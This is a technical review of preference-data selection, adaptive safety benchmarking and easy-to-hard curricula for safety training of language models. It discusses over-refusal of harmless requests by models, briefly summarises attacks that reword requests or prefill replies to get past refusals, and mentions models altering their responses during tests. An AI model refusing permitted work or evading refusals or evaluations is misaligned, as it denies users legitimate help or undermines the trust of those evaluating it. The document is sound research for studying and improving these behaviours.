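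The method never discards the hardest cell, which holds complex prompts with similar responses, and its largest gains over DPO came on test prompts of that kind. This suggests that a model can learn from hard pairs if it reaches them gradually. But the gradual order may not explain all of the gains, because the method also updates DPO's reference model during training and uses three pairs per prompt, while the ordinary DPO baseline used one. Without the reference model updates, the MT-Bench score fell to 7.40, a larger loss than from ignoring prompt complexity. The paper is also careless in places, naming its complexity measure in two different ways and calling some of its reasoning scores "hypothesized", so its small differences are weak evidence.

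### Whether hard pairs can still teach something

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, confirm part of the result using a different measure of difficulty, the gap between the two responses' ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO worked best on the group with the largest gaps and worst on the group with the smallest.

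They blame the training method. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for the clear pairs, then trains the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Performance improved further, so these pairs were not beyond the model's capacity. However, they may not be the pairs that Selective DPO removes, since Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps predict validation loss poorly. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) adds that pairs with the same gap can differ greatly in quality, because two excellent responses can be as close as two bad ones.

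Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) challenge Selective DPO more directly in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used an already trained model to rank pairs by how strongly it favored the preferred response, and kept the lowest 10%, including pairs where the model favored the other response. After DPO on this hardest tenth, an 8-billion-parameter model had length-controlled win rates of 17.9% to 20.6% on four datasets, and on three of them it beat training on all the data. A version of Selective DPO limited to 10% of the data scored 16.6% to 18.1%, and never did better than a random tenth.

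The 10% limit put Selective DPO at a severe disadvantage, because the easiest tenth of a dataset contains little that a model needs to learn. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues describe the baseline's selection rule differently from Gao and colleagues, so their experiment was not a replication. It still shows that the hardest pairs are not always harmful.

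The best pairs to train on may be those that reduce the loss on other pairs by a moderate amount. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much an update on each pair would reduce the loss on separate validation pairs. Training on the third of pairs with the lowest values made the model worse at predicting preferences, and training on the third with the highest values led to overfitting. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. They used an approximation that takes less compute to select 64% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. The model trained on these pairs beat its starting version in 84% of comparisons on UltraFeedback, compared with 78% after training on all the pairs and 64% after training on only the discarded ones.

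Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, whereas Qi and colleagues report that pairs hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Both can be true because two models can rank pairs similarly by difficulty but benefit from different parts of the ranking. Gao and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, which helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own ranking.

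Selection may matter less when the model keeps writing new responses. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, and then the pairs whose rewards differed most. This method had no consistent advantage over random choice and made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times as slow, though it prevented some collapses in a fragile 2-billion-parameter model. They tested only this selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their result does not rule out a benefit from Selective DPO on a fixed dataset.

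### Values that look like errors

High validation loss means a pair contradicts what the reference models learned from the other pairs. In the baby-talk examples, most labels teach the model to avoid that style, so the few that favour it produce a high loss. The filter removes bad labels here, but it would also remove a sincere minority judgement.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer gentle medical advice and 10% prefer blunt advice, and nothing in the prompts shows which kind the asker prefers. A reference model that learns these proportions has a loss of 0.11 on the majority's pairs and 2.30 on the minority's. Selective DPO would remove the minority's pairs first, and the final model would train on data in which everyone seems to agree. If raters were evenly divided, every pair would have a loss of 0.69, and the filter could not distinguish this disagreement from a comparison the model had failed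 to learn.

Selective DPO may also drop pairs that show exceptions to a general rule. If the more complete answer is preferred in most pairs, the few in which a refusal is better may look like mistakes. Dropping them would leave the model with fewer examples of when to break the rule.

This danger follows from the formula, but Gao and colleagues did not check whose judgements or which values their filter removed. Their main dataset would have been poorly suited to that check, because its labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and ratings from a single rater leave out most disagreement between people. The validation set that Zhang and colleagues use has a similar limitation. It comes from the same data as the training pairs, so a rare value could look unhelpful only because few validation pairs reflect it.

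To separate judgement calls from mistakes, a trainer needs several people to judge the same pair. If they agree but the model has a high loss, the pair may teach a rare value or a difficult skill, which is a reason to keep it. If they disagree, the trainer must decide whether the model should follow the majority, present both views or ask the user, and validation loss doesn't show which is right. A trainer with only one label per pair can at least read a sample of the discarded pairs and check whether far too many come from any one topic or group of raters.

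## Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models: safety is more than one trait

A method that ranks prompts by a single difficulty number assumes that they all measure the same trait. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published evidence that common safety prompts measure more than one. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

They gave eight benchmarks with 5,255 items to as many as 192 chat models and collected one response per item. They dropped unusable items, such as those that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations between these abilities. This step used the 134 models with a valid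 score on every remaining item.

Safety appears to be more than one trait. If it were one trait, a model that did well on one benchmark would tend to do well on all of them, and a single factor would explain most of the variance in the abilities. A single factor explained only 47%, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores responses |
|---|---|---|---|
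| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity |
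| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Health requests whose harm depends on context | String matching |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

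The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for a second. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a model to the individual items, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for unseen language models. Adding a third helped about half as much, and the two-trait model scored best on BIC, the stricter criterion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that use string matching, which searches responses for set phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The name "truthfulness" is imperfect because Do-Not-Answer tests refusals.

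### What an average hides

When models that score high on one benchmark tend to score low on another, averaging the two cancels out part of what they measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of models from 25 adaptively chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging. The reversed average is easier to measure precisely, but it measures strictness. It would be a bad training target because a model that refused everything would get the top score.

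Even a single benchmark can combine several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items. They compared statistical models that give each language model a single ability with one that gives it three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On responses not used for fitting, the three-ability model gave the actual result a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best one-ability model. The abilities for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, but their correlations with the copyright ability were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model memorized it, which has little to do with recognizing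 harm.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), by contrast, finds that one trait is enough to describe responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. Both results can be right, because the number of traits needed depends on which items and models a study includes. For example, a set of only harmful requests cannot show whether models that refuse more of them also answer fewer harmless ones.

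### Ten items instead of hundreds

Adaptive tests can still work well within one benchmark. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. The model rankings they produced correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. Both methods use 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmark, so the benefit of adaptive selection is the lower error. This advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

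Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues had reported similar savings in June in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). They used six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each, and measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On the benchmarks where adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90, it skipped at least 80% of the items.

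The two studies differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 against 0.90). The results do not directly conflict, because Spagliardi and colleagues measured rankings, of only ten held-out models at a time, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured errors in scores. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with 11,435 items, adaptive selection did much worse than random. About 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

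Like GETA's value tests, both sets of adaptive tests assume that one trait explains the responses they analyse. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest multidimensional models for future work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that fitted items can help auditors detect when a model has altered its responses during a test or when a provider has switched models.

### Items that look good by luck

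An adaptive test selects items by their estimated discrimination, which can differ from their true discrimination. Suppose an item separates strong and weak models only moderately well, but in the calibration sample the strong models happen to pass it and the weak ones happen to fail. Its estimated discrimination will be too high. In a pool of thousands of items, many will be overestimated this way, and a test that picks the highest estimates will tend to select them, a problem psychometricians call capitalization on chance.

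*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulation with 100 items that all had a true discrimination of 1.4. Small calibration errors spread the estimates between 1.29 and 1.52. A test made of the ten items that looked most informative seemed to provide 20% more information than it did. This overestimate grows when the items are calibrated on fewer test-takers or when the pool is large compared with the test.

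Language model studies have both problems. With few models, it may happen that every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, which makes the item's best-fitting discrimination infinite. To check for luck, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted the items separately in each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination has a peak information only 8% as high as the tester expected.

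They reduced the problem by regularizing the fit, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values unless the data strongly support them. The top items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. All their main results use these regularized estimates.

Luck may also explain the failure on SafetyBench. After setting aside ten models for testing, Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 left to calibrate 11,435 items. On AIR-Bench, where adaptive selection worked well, they had 72 models and half as many items. A trainer who selected prompts by discrimination as well as pass rate would face the same risk, and could check for it in the same way, by choosing prompts with one group of models and testing them on another.

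### When one trait can make up for another

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

P = σ(a·θ − d), where a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

The number d sets the item's overall difficulty. Some authors write + d instead, which only reverses its sign. If an item measures only one trait, all but one of its discriminations are zero. A discrimination can be negative, which means a higher value of that trait makes a pass less likely, as with refusal strictness on OR-Bench-Hard.

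The formula adds the traits, so a high value on one can compensate for a low value on the other. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 1, a model with θ = (0.5, 0.5) has a 50% chance of passing, and so does a model with θ = (3, −2). This makes sense when either trait can produce the right response. A model might refuse a disguised request for help with a weapon because it detects the disguise, or because it refuses anything that mentions weapons.

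Other items require both traits. To answer a medical question that looks dangerous, a model must be willing to answer and must also know the facts, and no amount of willingness can replace the knowledge. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives a second formula for such cases, which multiplies the chances of success on each trait:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

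With both discriminations at 1 and both difficulties at 0, the model with θ = (0.5, 0.5) now passes 39% of the time, and the model with θ = (3, −2) only 11%. A model's overall chance of passing cannot be higher than its chance on its weakest trait.

### How a 50% target can loosen refusals

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests but answers only half of the harmless requests that resemble them. A sampler that selects prompts with pass rates near 50% will favour the harmless requests. If every harmful request has a 90% pass rate, a sampler that keeps only prompts between 25% and 75% will drop all the harmful ones. If it chooses prompts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, from equal numbers of each kind, 74% of its choices will be harmless.

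Dynamic sampling, which removes only unanimous groups, also shifts the balance between harmful and harmless groups. With eight rollouts, it would remove 43% of the harmful groups and less than 1% of the harmless ones, so a batch that started half harmful would be 36% harmful after filtering.

Training on the harmless requests can raise their pass rate by making the model less strict or by making it more discerning, meaning better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Let θ₁ be strictness and θ₂ be discernment, and suppose the model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(θ₁ + θ₂) and answers a harmless one with probability σ(θ₂ − θ₁). The table shows what happens if strictness falls by 1 or discernment rises by 1.

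| Model | Strictness θ₁ | Discernment θ₂ | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Less strict | 0.1 | 1.1 | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| More discerning | 1.1 | 2.1 | 96% | 73% | 85% |

The pass rate on harmless requests is the same in both cases, so a trainer who looked only at those prompts could not tell which had happened. The average pass rate also rises in both cases, even though the less strict model now complies with 23% of harmful requests instead of 10%.

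The sampler would eventually partly correct itself. Once refusals had fallen to 77%, it would be about as likely to choose a harmful request as a harmless one, and training would start to strengthen refusals again. But the sampler reacts only after the model has become less safe, and it treats a 50% refusal rate as ideal for training. For a model that answers nearly everything, the sampler would instead choose harmful requests more often, and training might make the model refuse too much.

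This example is a calculation, and real training may raise discernment more than it lowers strictness. But training on harmless requests alone does not favor either change.

### Quotas

The simplest remedy is to fix the share of each kind of prompt and match difficulty only within each kind. Designers of adaptive tests for people do something similar to keep a mathematics test from becoming, for example, all algebra. *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing* (van der Linden, 2005) describes a method called spiraling, in which the computer rotates between categories of items in fixed proportions.

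In reinforcement learning, the quota has to apply after filtering. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained models on several kinds of reasoning puzzles and found that removing prompts whose rollouts all got the same result left too few prompts of some kinds. Their sampler sets a target number for each kind and keeps drawing until it has enough prompts with mixed results. It also estimates how many prompts it will lose and draws extra to compensate. With eight rollouts per prompt, it would draw about 1.8 times as many harmful requests as it needed at a 90% refusal rate and 13 times as many at 99%, so a strict quota requires much more sampling once a model refuses reliably.

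Ramesh and colleagues also gave more weight to kinds of puzzles where the model was weak or improving slowly. On nine sets of puzzles, accuracy on the worst set was 16 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, which removes unanimous groups. The setting that produced these gains lowered average accuracy. The experiments did not include safety prompts, but the filter causes the skewed batches, so they would occur with safety prompts too.

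Safety training already uses fixed mixtures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with one harmless task for every five harmful ones, and with safety tasks fixed at 5% of the overall mixture. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 2.1% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the harmful prompts that were hardest for it. When the researchers added an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, the rate rose to 5.1%. But the added prompts also lowered the rate at which this model and a 3-billion-parameter one refused harmless requests of that kind, by 22 to 35 percentage points on two tests. A trainer has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because the pass rates do not measure how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary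 refusal.

Equal numbers of prompts do not guarantee equal influence either. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produce much larger updates than others without producing larger improvements. A trainer who uses a quota therefore needs to test the model on held-out prompts of each kind.

### Separate ability estimates

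Held-out prompts also let a trainer estimate the traits separately. In the example above, strictness is half the difference between the log-odds of passing the two kinds of prompt, and discernment is half their sum. If strictness falls while discernment stays at 1.1, the trainer should add harmful requests or change the reward. Real prompts would not fit these formulas exactly, so the estimates would be approximate.

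*MRACL* (Liu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method from the Chinese company Du Xiaoman Financial that scores each prompt separately on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A language model rates responses from 0 to 10 on each quality, and MRACL averages the ratings for each prompt. It then averages these scores over all prompts, quality by quality, to estimate the current abilities of the model being trained. Early in training, MRACL favours prompts whose scores are close to these overall averages. Later, it favours prompts whose scores are low but balanced across the qualities. Throughout, it gives some preference to prompts whose scores are rising and to prompts it has rarely used.

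Suppose the model averages 6 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. One prompt is rated 6 and 6, and another 2 and 10. MRACL prioritizes the first because it is closer to the model's average and more balanced, whereas a method that added the ratings would treat the two alike, since both total 12. MRACL thus avoids training on prompts where the qualities conflict, but it would also tend to postpone prompts that could correct over-refusal. A harmless request that the model refuses would typically get a low helpfulness rating and a high harmlessness rating, like the second prompt.

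MRACL improved a 7-billion-parameter model 1.62 times as fast as DUMP, a method that selects prompts by a single combined signal. After 100 steps, judges preferred the MRACL-trained model's responses to the starting model's in 63.1% of comparisons on average. The figure was 60.9% for SPEED-RL, which selects prompts by pass rate, and 57.4% for training without a curriculum. Training rewarded four qualities but not harmlessness, so any change in harmlessness was a side effect. Between steps 50 and 100, the harmlessness win rate fell by 1 to 1.5 points for DUMP and by 1 point for SPEED-RL on both sets of test prompts, while it rose by 1 to 2.5 points for MRACL. The losses for DUMP and SPEED-RL are the kind to expect from the refusal example, but each set had only 200 prompts, so changes this small could easily be noise.

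In a second experiment, training rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness. MRACL raised helpfulness more than the other methods did, but harmlessness ended up similar for all of them. The researchers suggest that MRACL is more useful with three or more objectives. MRACL adds the separate ratings into one reward before updating the model, so a gain in one quality can still offset a loss in another.

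*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the reward instead. It prioritizes safety for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts it uses a minimum, so a high safety score cannot make up for an unhelpful answer. In the multiplied formula above, strength on one trait likewise cannot make up for a failure on another.

### Differences between models and changes within one

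The three factors describe differences among 134 models, so they do not show how any one model will change during training. A correlation of −0.7 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so some models do better on both than the trend suggests. The trend may also reflect how developers have trained their models so far rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

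Some experiments suggest that the trade-off can be weakened. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed explicit statements of refusal from safety training responses. The models then refused fewer harmless requests, and their safety stayed about the same on four benchmarks of attempts to get past safeguards. In early work on Beam, increasing one model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7%. The pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, so the trade-off remained but was much milder.

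Studies of a model's internal workings can find yet another structure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals caused by harmful requests with refusals caused by a lack of knowledge. It finds that both begin with a shared internal commitment to refuse, then develop differently. Training that changed the shared part could therefore affect both kinds of refusal, even if they appeared unrelated in a comparison between models.

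A different collection of models could also produce different factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full collection included 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and results from related models are not independent. For the same reasons, the near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness does not show whether a safety curriculum built on refusals would also make a particular model more truthful. Finding out requires testing the same model on both traits before and after training.

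## Staged-Competence: an easy-to-hard curriculum for safety training

Selective DPO improved judged helpfulness by leaving out the hardest preference pairs, and the order of the remaining pairs made little difference. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report better results from an easy-to-hard order in safety training. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses DPO to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trained model also refuses more requests from sources outside its training data. They posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it in November after repeating the main training runs.

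### Cleaning the preference pairs

Kumar and colleagues took their pairs from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither collection labels safety in a way that suits DPO. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response is only the safer of the two, and the GPT-4o-mini judge classified it as unsafe in 82% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just the less helpful one, and the judge rated it safe in 87% of pairs. In one example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the refusal is marked as the worse response.

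The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. They trained each model on about 7,400 of these and used another 1,093 for validation and 2,185 for testing.

### Scoring difficulty from one reply

The starting models were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in safeguards other developers had removed. On average, they gave harmful responses to 85% of the harmful test requests, so training had to teach them to refuse almost from scratch.

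Before training, the model writes one reply to each prompt. A small separate network, called a sentence encoder, converts this reply and the pair's two responses into lists of numbers. The difficulty score compares them:

m = cos(reply, safe response) − cos(reply, unsafe response)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the encoder represents two texts identically. If the reply has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If those similarities are instead 0.4 and 0.7, m is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard.

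This score takes little computation, but it is rough. The model samples its reply at random, so a second reply could put the same pair elsewhere in the order, just as a second set of rollouts can change a difficulty label. The encoder also measures how similar two texts are, not how safe they are, so a refusal that repeats the wording of a request may look similar to a harmful answer on the same topic. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a stronger encoder would order the pairs better.

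### The square-root schedule

Staged-Competence sorts the pairs by this score and divides them into three equal stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones.

The timetable comes from Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that as the pool of available examples grows, training is less likely to draw any particular one, so new examples should arrive more slowly. Let c be the share of examples available at time t. They made its growth inversely proportional to its size:

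dc/dt = P/c

P is a constant. If c starts at c₀ and reaches 1 at time T, the solution is:

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²)

With c₀ = 0.1, the share available a quarter of the way through a stage is √(0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01), or about 51%. Kumar and colleagues set c₀ to 0.01, which gives 50%. The share reaches 71% halfway through and 87% after three quarters.

The schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let d be a pair's position within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If every batch is drawn at random from the available pool, a pair is drawn about 2(1 − d) times as often, on average, as under uniform sampling. Each stage has as many draws as five passes through its data, so the easiest pair comes up about ten times, one of middle difficulty five times, and the hardest almost never. The easier half of the stage receives 75% of all draws, the hardest tenth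 receives 1%, and about 10% of the stage's pairs are never drawn.

Platanios and colleagues had less of this imbalance because they kept training on the full dataset after c reached 1, whereas a stage in Staged-Competence ends at that point. The method therefore combines an easy-to-hard order with partial exclusion of hard pairs, which makes it more like Selective DPO than its name suggests.

### Competence by the clock

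Platanios and colleagues call c(t) the learner's competence, but their formula depends only on time. A quarter of the way through a stage, a model gets half of the pairs whether it has learned nothing or has already mastered them. Nothing the model does during training affects which pairs come next, so Staged-Competence is not adaptive in the way that a computerized adaptive test is.

Lalor and Yu made the same criticism of the original schedule in 2020. Their method measures ability on about 1,000 sampled examples in each pass through the data, so its pool can also shrink. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measures competence from performance on a development set instead. Translation models with little training data improve slowly at first, so a fixed schedule can add harder examples too early.

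To measure competence in safety training, a trainer would first need the difficulty of each pair on the same scale as the model's ability. The score m is not on such a scale, since a value of 0.3 does not correspond to any particular chance that the model will favour the safe response. The trainer could estimate the difficulties by recording which response each of many models favours in each pair and fitting a Rasch model to the results. The trainer would also need to keep some anchor pairs out of training and regularly check how many the model orders correctly. This check requires only the model's probabilities for existing responses, not new text. The 1,093 validation pairs would be enough. If the model had an 89% chance of ordering each one correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability would be about 0.1 units.

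It is less clear that measuring competence would improve the results. Lalor and Yu compared methods on six language classification tasks. For a network trained from scratch, their measured schedule was the most accurate on five tasks. For BERT, which was already pretrained, it was the most accurate on only two, and the square-root timetable with item response theory difficulties was best on the other four. Better difficulty estimates helped more consistently. Replacing sentence length with item response theory difficulties in BERT's square-root timetable raised accuracy on all six tasks, in one case from 77% to 85%.

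A schedule based on measured ability can also get stuck. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) warns that a weak model may receive so few examples at the start that it stops improving and never receives more.

### Resetting the reference model

Kumar and colleagues took the idea of stages from Curri-DPO, an earlier method by Pattnaik and colleagues for general helpfulness. Curri-DPO makes three pairs from four ranked responses to each prompt. The best and worst responses form the easy pair, the best and third-best form the medium pair, and the top two form the hard pair. These labels are relative to each prompt, so an easy pair from one prompt can be harder than a hard pair from another. Curri-DPO also shuffles the pairs within each stage. Staged-Competence orders all pairs together from easy to hard and keeps that order within each stage.

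Both methods replace DPO's reference model with the current model after each stage. DPO measures rewards relative to the reference, so this resets every reward to zero. A well-learned pair whose weight in the update had fallen to 0.12 returns to 0.5. The reset also lets the model move further from its starting point, because the penalty now measures distance from a more recent version of the model.

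After Staged-Competence, the average gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large as after standard DPO. The gap jumped at the start of each stage. Kumar and colleagues take the jumps as confirmation that each level of difficulty supplies a fresh training signal, but they are weak evidence for the curriculum because resetting the reference model raises the weights of well-learned pairs whatever their order.

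### Fewer harmful responses

The researchers trained each model three times with each method, using different random seeds but the same cleaned data and number of steps. They then tested the trained models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests. The average share of harmful responses was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence.

They also tried five attacks that reword a request, add text to it or write the beginning of the model's reply. The average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. They tuned three of the attacks separately to each trained model, so a poor match between attack and model does not explain all of the improvement.

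Training also affected more than the first words of a reply. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0 after Staged-Competence and 3.3 after standard DPO. The larger reduction may help explain why the Staged-Competence model better resists attacks that supply the start of the reply, although it could also follow from the larger overall change in the model.

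The conference abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reported larger reductions, of 16% for harmful responses and 20% for attacks. Repeating the runs evidently changed the results. In a single run on Qwen3-8B, Staged-Competence brought harmful responses down to 4.0%, but the average over three runs, with slightly less training data, was 13.3%. Several of the paper's other findings still come from single runs, including that 75% of the data is enough to match standard DPO and that the advantage grows with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

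GPT-4o-mini cleaned the training data and graded the final responses, so a consistent error in its judgments could affect both. Two of the researchers checked 200 responses without seeing its grades, and it agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had missed a harmful response, so the true rates of harmful responses are probably somewhat higher for every method.

Staged-Competence did little harm to other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than after standard DPO. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look unsafe, was at most 1.1%. XSTest may be too easy to reveal over-refusal, since the rate after standard DPO was also low, between 0% and 1.6%. A harder set such as OR-Bench-Hard would be a better check.

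The quality of the data seems to matter at least as much as the curriculum. Another single-run experiment used about 36,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a larger and noisier dataset. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 72% of test requests after standard DPO and 66% after Staged-Competence, compared with 22% and 14% after training on the smaller, cleaned dataset. On Qwen3-8B, however, Staged-Competence reduced the BeaverTails figure from 59% to 23%, so the curriculum can sometimes offset much of the effect of noisy data.

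Staged-Competence has less room to improve ordinary chat models. When Kumar and colleagues started from the original models with their safeguards intact, standard DPO already left harmful response rates between 0% and 6.7%. The largest improvement with Staged-Competence was a drop from 6.7% to 3.8%.

### Separating order, sampling and resets

The paper compares five training methods, so readers can estimate what each part contributes. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three sets of requests.

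| Method | Order of pairs | Reference resets | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Square-root sampling | Growing pool | No | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Yes | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
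| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool in each | Yes | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The cleaned dataset does not have four ranked responses per prompt, so the Curri-DPO row tests the method's stages and resets but not its original way of making pairs.

Square-root sampling contributed the most, lowering the average by 9 to 10 points both on its own and when added to stages with resets. The stages and resets together lowered it by 4 to 4.5 points, with or without square-root sampling. Much of the sampling effect comes from Qwen3-8B, where square-root sampling produced a 19-point drop. On Llama-3-8B the drop was 4 points, slightly less than with the fixed easy-to-hard order.

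The sequential method gives the cleanest evidence about the effect of order, because it changes the order of pairs without drawing easy ones more often. It lowered the average by 4.2 points and improved on standard DPO on every test set for every model. But on Qwen3-8B the differences were small compared with the variation between standard DPO runs.

This benefit is somewhat surprising. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested supervised training and reinforcement learning on synthetic deduction problems with a fixed training budget, and found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order. Deduction and refusal are different enough that both results could be right. The sequential method also ends each pass with the pairs on which the model's original replies looked least safe, and those late updates could have a lasting effect. Training from hard to easy would help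 test this. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) includes this reversed order in its mathematics experiments, which keep the data, objective and budget the same.

The larger effect of square-root sampling is harder to attribute to order, since this method also nearly excludes the hardest pairs. A trainer could separate the two effects by drawing pairs in random order but with the same final frequencies. Resetting the reference after each random third of the data would show whether the resets help without a curriculum. Running standard DPO with a weaker penalty would show how much of the gain comes from letting the model change more. None of the five methods provides these comparisons, so the results are good evidence that the full method improves refusals but weaker evidence that the easy-to-hard order is the main reason.

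### How far the refusals generalize

The test requests differ from the training prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using their sentence representations. Given a random training prompt and a random test request, it correctly identified which was which 96% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the test set. For two random halves of the training data, the figure was 50%, as expected from guessing.

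The mix of topics also differed, with topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounting for 39% of the test requests. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rarer topics and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the more common ones. The paper emphasizes that the rarer topics had the larger drop in percentage points, but the proportional reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. It is still encouraging that rare topics benefited about as much as common ones.

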